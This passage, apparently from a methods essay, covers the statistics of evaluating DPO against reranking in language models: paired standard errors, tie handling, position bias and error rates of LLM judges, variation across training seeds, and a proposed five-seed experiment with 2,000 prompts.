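This gives standard errors of 8.5 points for Natural Questions and 8.8 for ELI5. The 95% interval for Natural Questions runs from about −32 to +1 points, so it barely includes zero. The interval for ELI5 runs from about −18 to +16 points, which is compatible with severe overlap, perfect addition or strong reinforcement. At this level of noise, detecting a 5-point interaction on Natural Questions would take about 2,600 questions.

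A small sample is also poor evidence that two systems are equally good. Someone who claims that reranking makes preference training unnecessary has to show that any remaining difference is too small to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests for a similar problem. These tests require researchers to decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant.

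If the two reranked systems are equal, a study needs about 860 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the win rate lies between 45% and 55%, and about 2,400 to show that it lies between 47% and 53%.

### Testing every system on the same prompts

The GopherCite standard errors above treat the four cells as if each had its own set of questions. In fact all four systems answered the same questions, and some questions are hard for every system. Subtracting one system's result from another's on each question removes much of this shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between systems A and B as

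$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their scores across questions. For an interaction, if every pair of cells has the same correlation and similar variance, the standard error shrinks by a factor of about √(1 − ρ). A correlation of only 0.12 would be enough to make GopherCite's Natural Questions interaction significant at the 5% level. With a correlation of 0.5, its standard error would fall from 8.5 to 6.0 points. Published averages can't settle this, because the calculation needs the four results for each question.

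In the student project, the p-value for the difference between the two temperatures depends heavily on which prompts the system lost at each. It lost 13 prompts at temperature 0.6 and 25 at temperature 1.0. If it lost the same 13 at both temperatures, plus 12 more at 1.0, a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.0005. If the two sets of losses have no prompts in common, the p-value is about 0.07.

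A study can also reduce noise by sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging the results. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With reranking, each repeat needs a fresh set of N candidates, so ten repeats of best-of-4 require 40 answers per prompt. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the system under test. In a reranking study, a lower temperature would also reduce the variety that the selector needs.

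Repeated measurements of one prompt do not count as new prompts. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) had three experts compare two models on 150 prompts, which produced 450 verdicts. Both models were trained with SFT and DPO, but one had extra preference pairs in its DPO data. The experts preferred that model in 28.0% of verdicts and the other in 20.9%. If the verdicts were independent, a one-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.02. Sencar and colleagues instead took a majority vote for each prompt and got a p-value of 0.166, which is not significant.

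Part of that difference comes from the voting rule, which dropped the quarter of prompts on which the experts reached no majority. Averaging the verdicts for each prompt would have kept those prompts while still counting each one once. Prompts that share a source text or paraphrase one another also need to be grouped, because their results are not independent. Miller found that accounting for such clusters roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test.

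### Ties, answer order and judges' mistakes

In the study by Sencar and colleagues, 36.4% of verdicts were ties, and the experts rejected both answers in another 14.7%. The win rate depends on how researchers count ties. Suppose the DPO system wins 33% of comparisons, loses 27% and ties 40%. Its win rate is 33% if ties count as non-wins, 53% if they count as half a win, and 55% if they are discarded. Detecting the lead takes about the same number of prompts, roughly 1,300, with either of the last two methods. But if reranking makes ties more common, discarding them leaves different prompts in the two comparisons used to estimate the interaction. Researchers should therefore report wins, losses and ties separately.

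When the judge is a language model, the order of the two answers can decide the verdict. A consistent judge should pick the same answer after the two swap places. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite failed this test on 25.3% of pairs and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 76.2%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found the same problem in a newer model, GPT-5.2, which gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset.

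These inconsistencies are most common when two answers are close in quality, according to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which tested judges on texts that teachers had compared for reading difficulty. Comparisons between two reranked systems are likely to include many close pairs. Randomising the order stops the judge from favouring one system, but it leaves noise that pulls the win rate towards 50%. If a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality on 40% of pairs, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%, and the study needs almost three times as many prompts to detect it. It is better to judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does.

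Nemotron scores each answer separately, so answer order could not affect the student project. A judge can still be wrong about which answer is better, though. Let w be DPO's true win rate, a the chance that the judge prefers the DPO answer when it is better, and b the chance that the judge prefers it when it is worse. The measured win rate is

$$w\,a + (1-w)\,b$$

With a = 75% and b = 25%, the judge makes mistakes equally often in both directions, and a true win rate of 60% appears as 55%, so the number of prompts needed rises from 194 to 783. With a = 85% and b = 35%, the judge favours DPO, which appears to win 60% of comparisons against an equally good system. Adding prompts would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds error rates like these into its estimates, which requires some information about how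 often the judge is right.

A judge that prefers long answers can make the gains from DPO and reranking seem to overlap when they don't. Suppose DPO's single answers are much longer than SFT's, and reranking brings the lengths closer together. The judge's bias would then favour DPO more without reranking than with it. If the bias were the same in both cases, it would partly cancel out when DPO's gains with and without reranking are compared.

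The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring this uncertainty made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Adding prompts makes the problem worse, because the reported interval narrows around an estimate that still depends on one judge.

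Asking the same judge again reduces only part of the judging error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in a judge's scores was noise between repeated scores for the same question, and averaging four scores would reduce that share to about 17%. But *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that consistent differences between judges contributed more to the variance of benchmark scores than random noise. It assigns several judges to the prompts in rotation, which costs no more per prompt than using one judge.

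### One training run is a sample of one

A study with thousands of prompts and perfect judges may still describe only one DPO model. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so the same recipe with a different seed gives a different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its training with new seeds and found that this variation was about twice as large as the usual sampling error.

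Estimates of how much DPO results vary between training runs differ widely. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points across three seeds. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and found that the standard deviation of their GSM8K accuracy was 0.61 points in one set of three runs and 2.27 in another set of five. A handful of runs therefore gives only a rough estimate of the variation.

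Averages can also hide differences between runs. *CaveBench* (2026) trained models with two other preference methods, SimPO and KTO, and tested their physical reasoning. Two SimPO runs had the same overall score. Two KTO runs differed by only 2.5 points overall, but on one group of 200 questions they scored 35.0% and 41.5%.

If DPO's win rate has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, a study of one run has a standard error of at least 2 points however many prompts it uses. From seed variation alone, the 95% interval for the mean win rate would be about ±5 points with three seeds and ±2.5 with five. In Li's comparison of DPO variants, the best variant beat ordinary DPO by 4.1 points over five seeds, but the difference was not significant after correcting for 19 comparisons.

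Each DPO run should start from an SFT model trained with the same seed, so that researchers can calculate DPO's gain within each seed and then average the gains. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reran every training stage this way, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reported DPO's gain over SFT for each of five seeds. In a four-cell experiment, the interaction should vary less than the gain itself, because the same two models appear with and without reranking. An unusually good DPO model will raise DPO's gain in both conditions, and the interaction is the difference between those two gains.

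Researchers also need to check that their seeds have an effect. Li found that a bug had made training runs with different seeds identical. An experiment with that bug would show no variation across seeds and so appear extremely reliable.

### A design that could answer the question

The following experiment would be large for a student project but manageable for a well-funded research group.

1. **Train five pairs of models.** For each of five seeds, train an SFT model and then a DPO model from it. Tune both stages on a separate set of prompts, so that a weak SFT baseline does not make DPO look better.
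2. **Collect 2,000 new prompts.** They should not share source texts or paraphrase one another. Label each one in advance by how often the SFT model answers similar prompts well, to test whether DPO helps most where good answers are rare.
3. **Generate the answers in the same way.** Sample 16 answers per prompt from every model, which makes 320,000 in total. Use one chosen at random as the single answer, and rerank either the first four or all 16. Choose each model's temperature on the tuning prompts, and repeat the test at one shared temperature.
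4. **Separate the three roles.** The selector should not supply DPO's training signal, and neither the selector nor that signal should act as a judge.
5. **Use several judges.** Rotate three language models from different developers across the prompts, with the same judge handling every comparison for a given prompt. Show each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties. Have people judge 300 of the prompts, to measure the judges' error rates with and without reranking.

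The experiment needs two main comparisons and three checks:

| Comparison | Purpose |
|---|---|
| DPO against SFT, both with reranking | Shows whether DPO is worth having in a system that reranks |
| DPO against SFT, both without reranking | Gives the other half of the interaction |
| SFT with reranking against SFT | Shows how much reranking achieves without DPO |
| DPO with reranking against DPO | Shows whether the selector still works on the DPO model's answers |
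| One SFT answer against another from the same model | Should give 50%, and exposes faults in sampling or judging |

The last row follows *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which compares two samples from the same model to see what result its method gives when there is no real difference. The selector's own scores provide a second check that requires no extra work. By those scores, the best of four SFT answers should beat a separate SFT answer 80% of the time. A figure near 94% would suggest that the single answers came from greedy decoding.

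The analysis should average the results for each prompt within a seed, then calculate uncertainty across both prompts and seeds. If the win rate varies by 2 points between seeds, the experiment could detect a lead of a little over 4 points in the main comparison and an interaction of a little over 5 points. The researchers should name the main comparison and the value of N before seeing any results. They should report the interaction in both percentage points and log-odds.

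Researchers should decide in advance how they will interpret the results. If the 95% interval for the reranked comparison is entirely above 50%, DPO improves a system that reranks, and if it is entirely below, DPO makes that system worse. If an equivalence test shows that the win rate is between 45% and 55%, reranking already provides nearly all of DPO's benefit. An interval from 48% to 58% would be inconclusive, and the researchers would need more prompts or more training runs, depending on which contributed more of the uncertainty.
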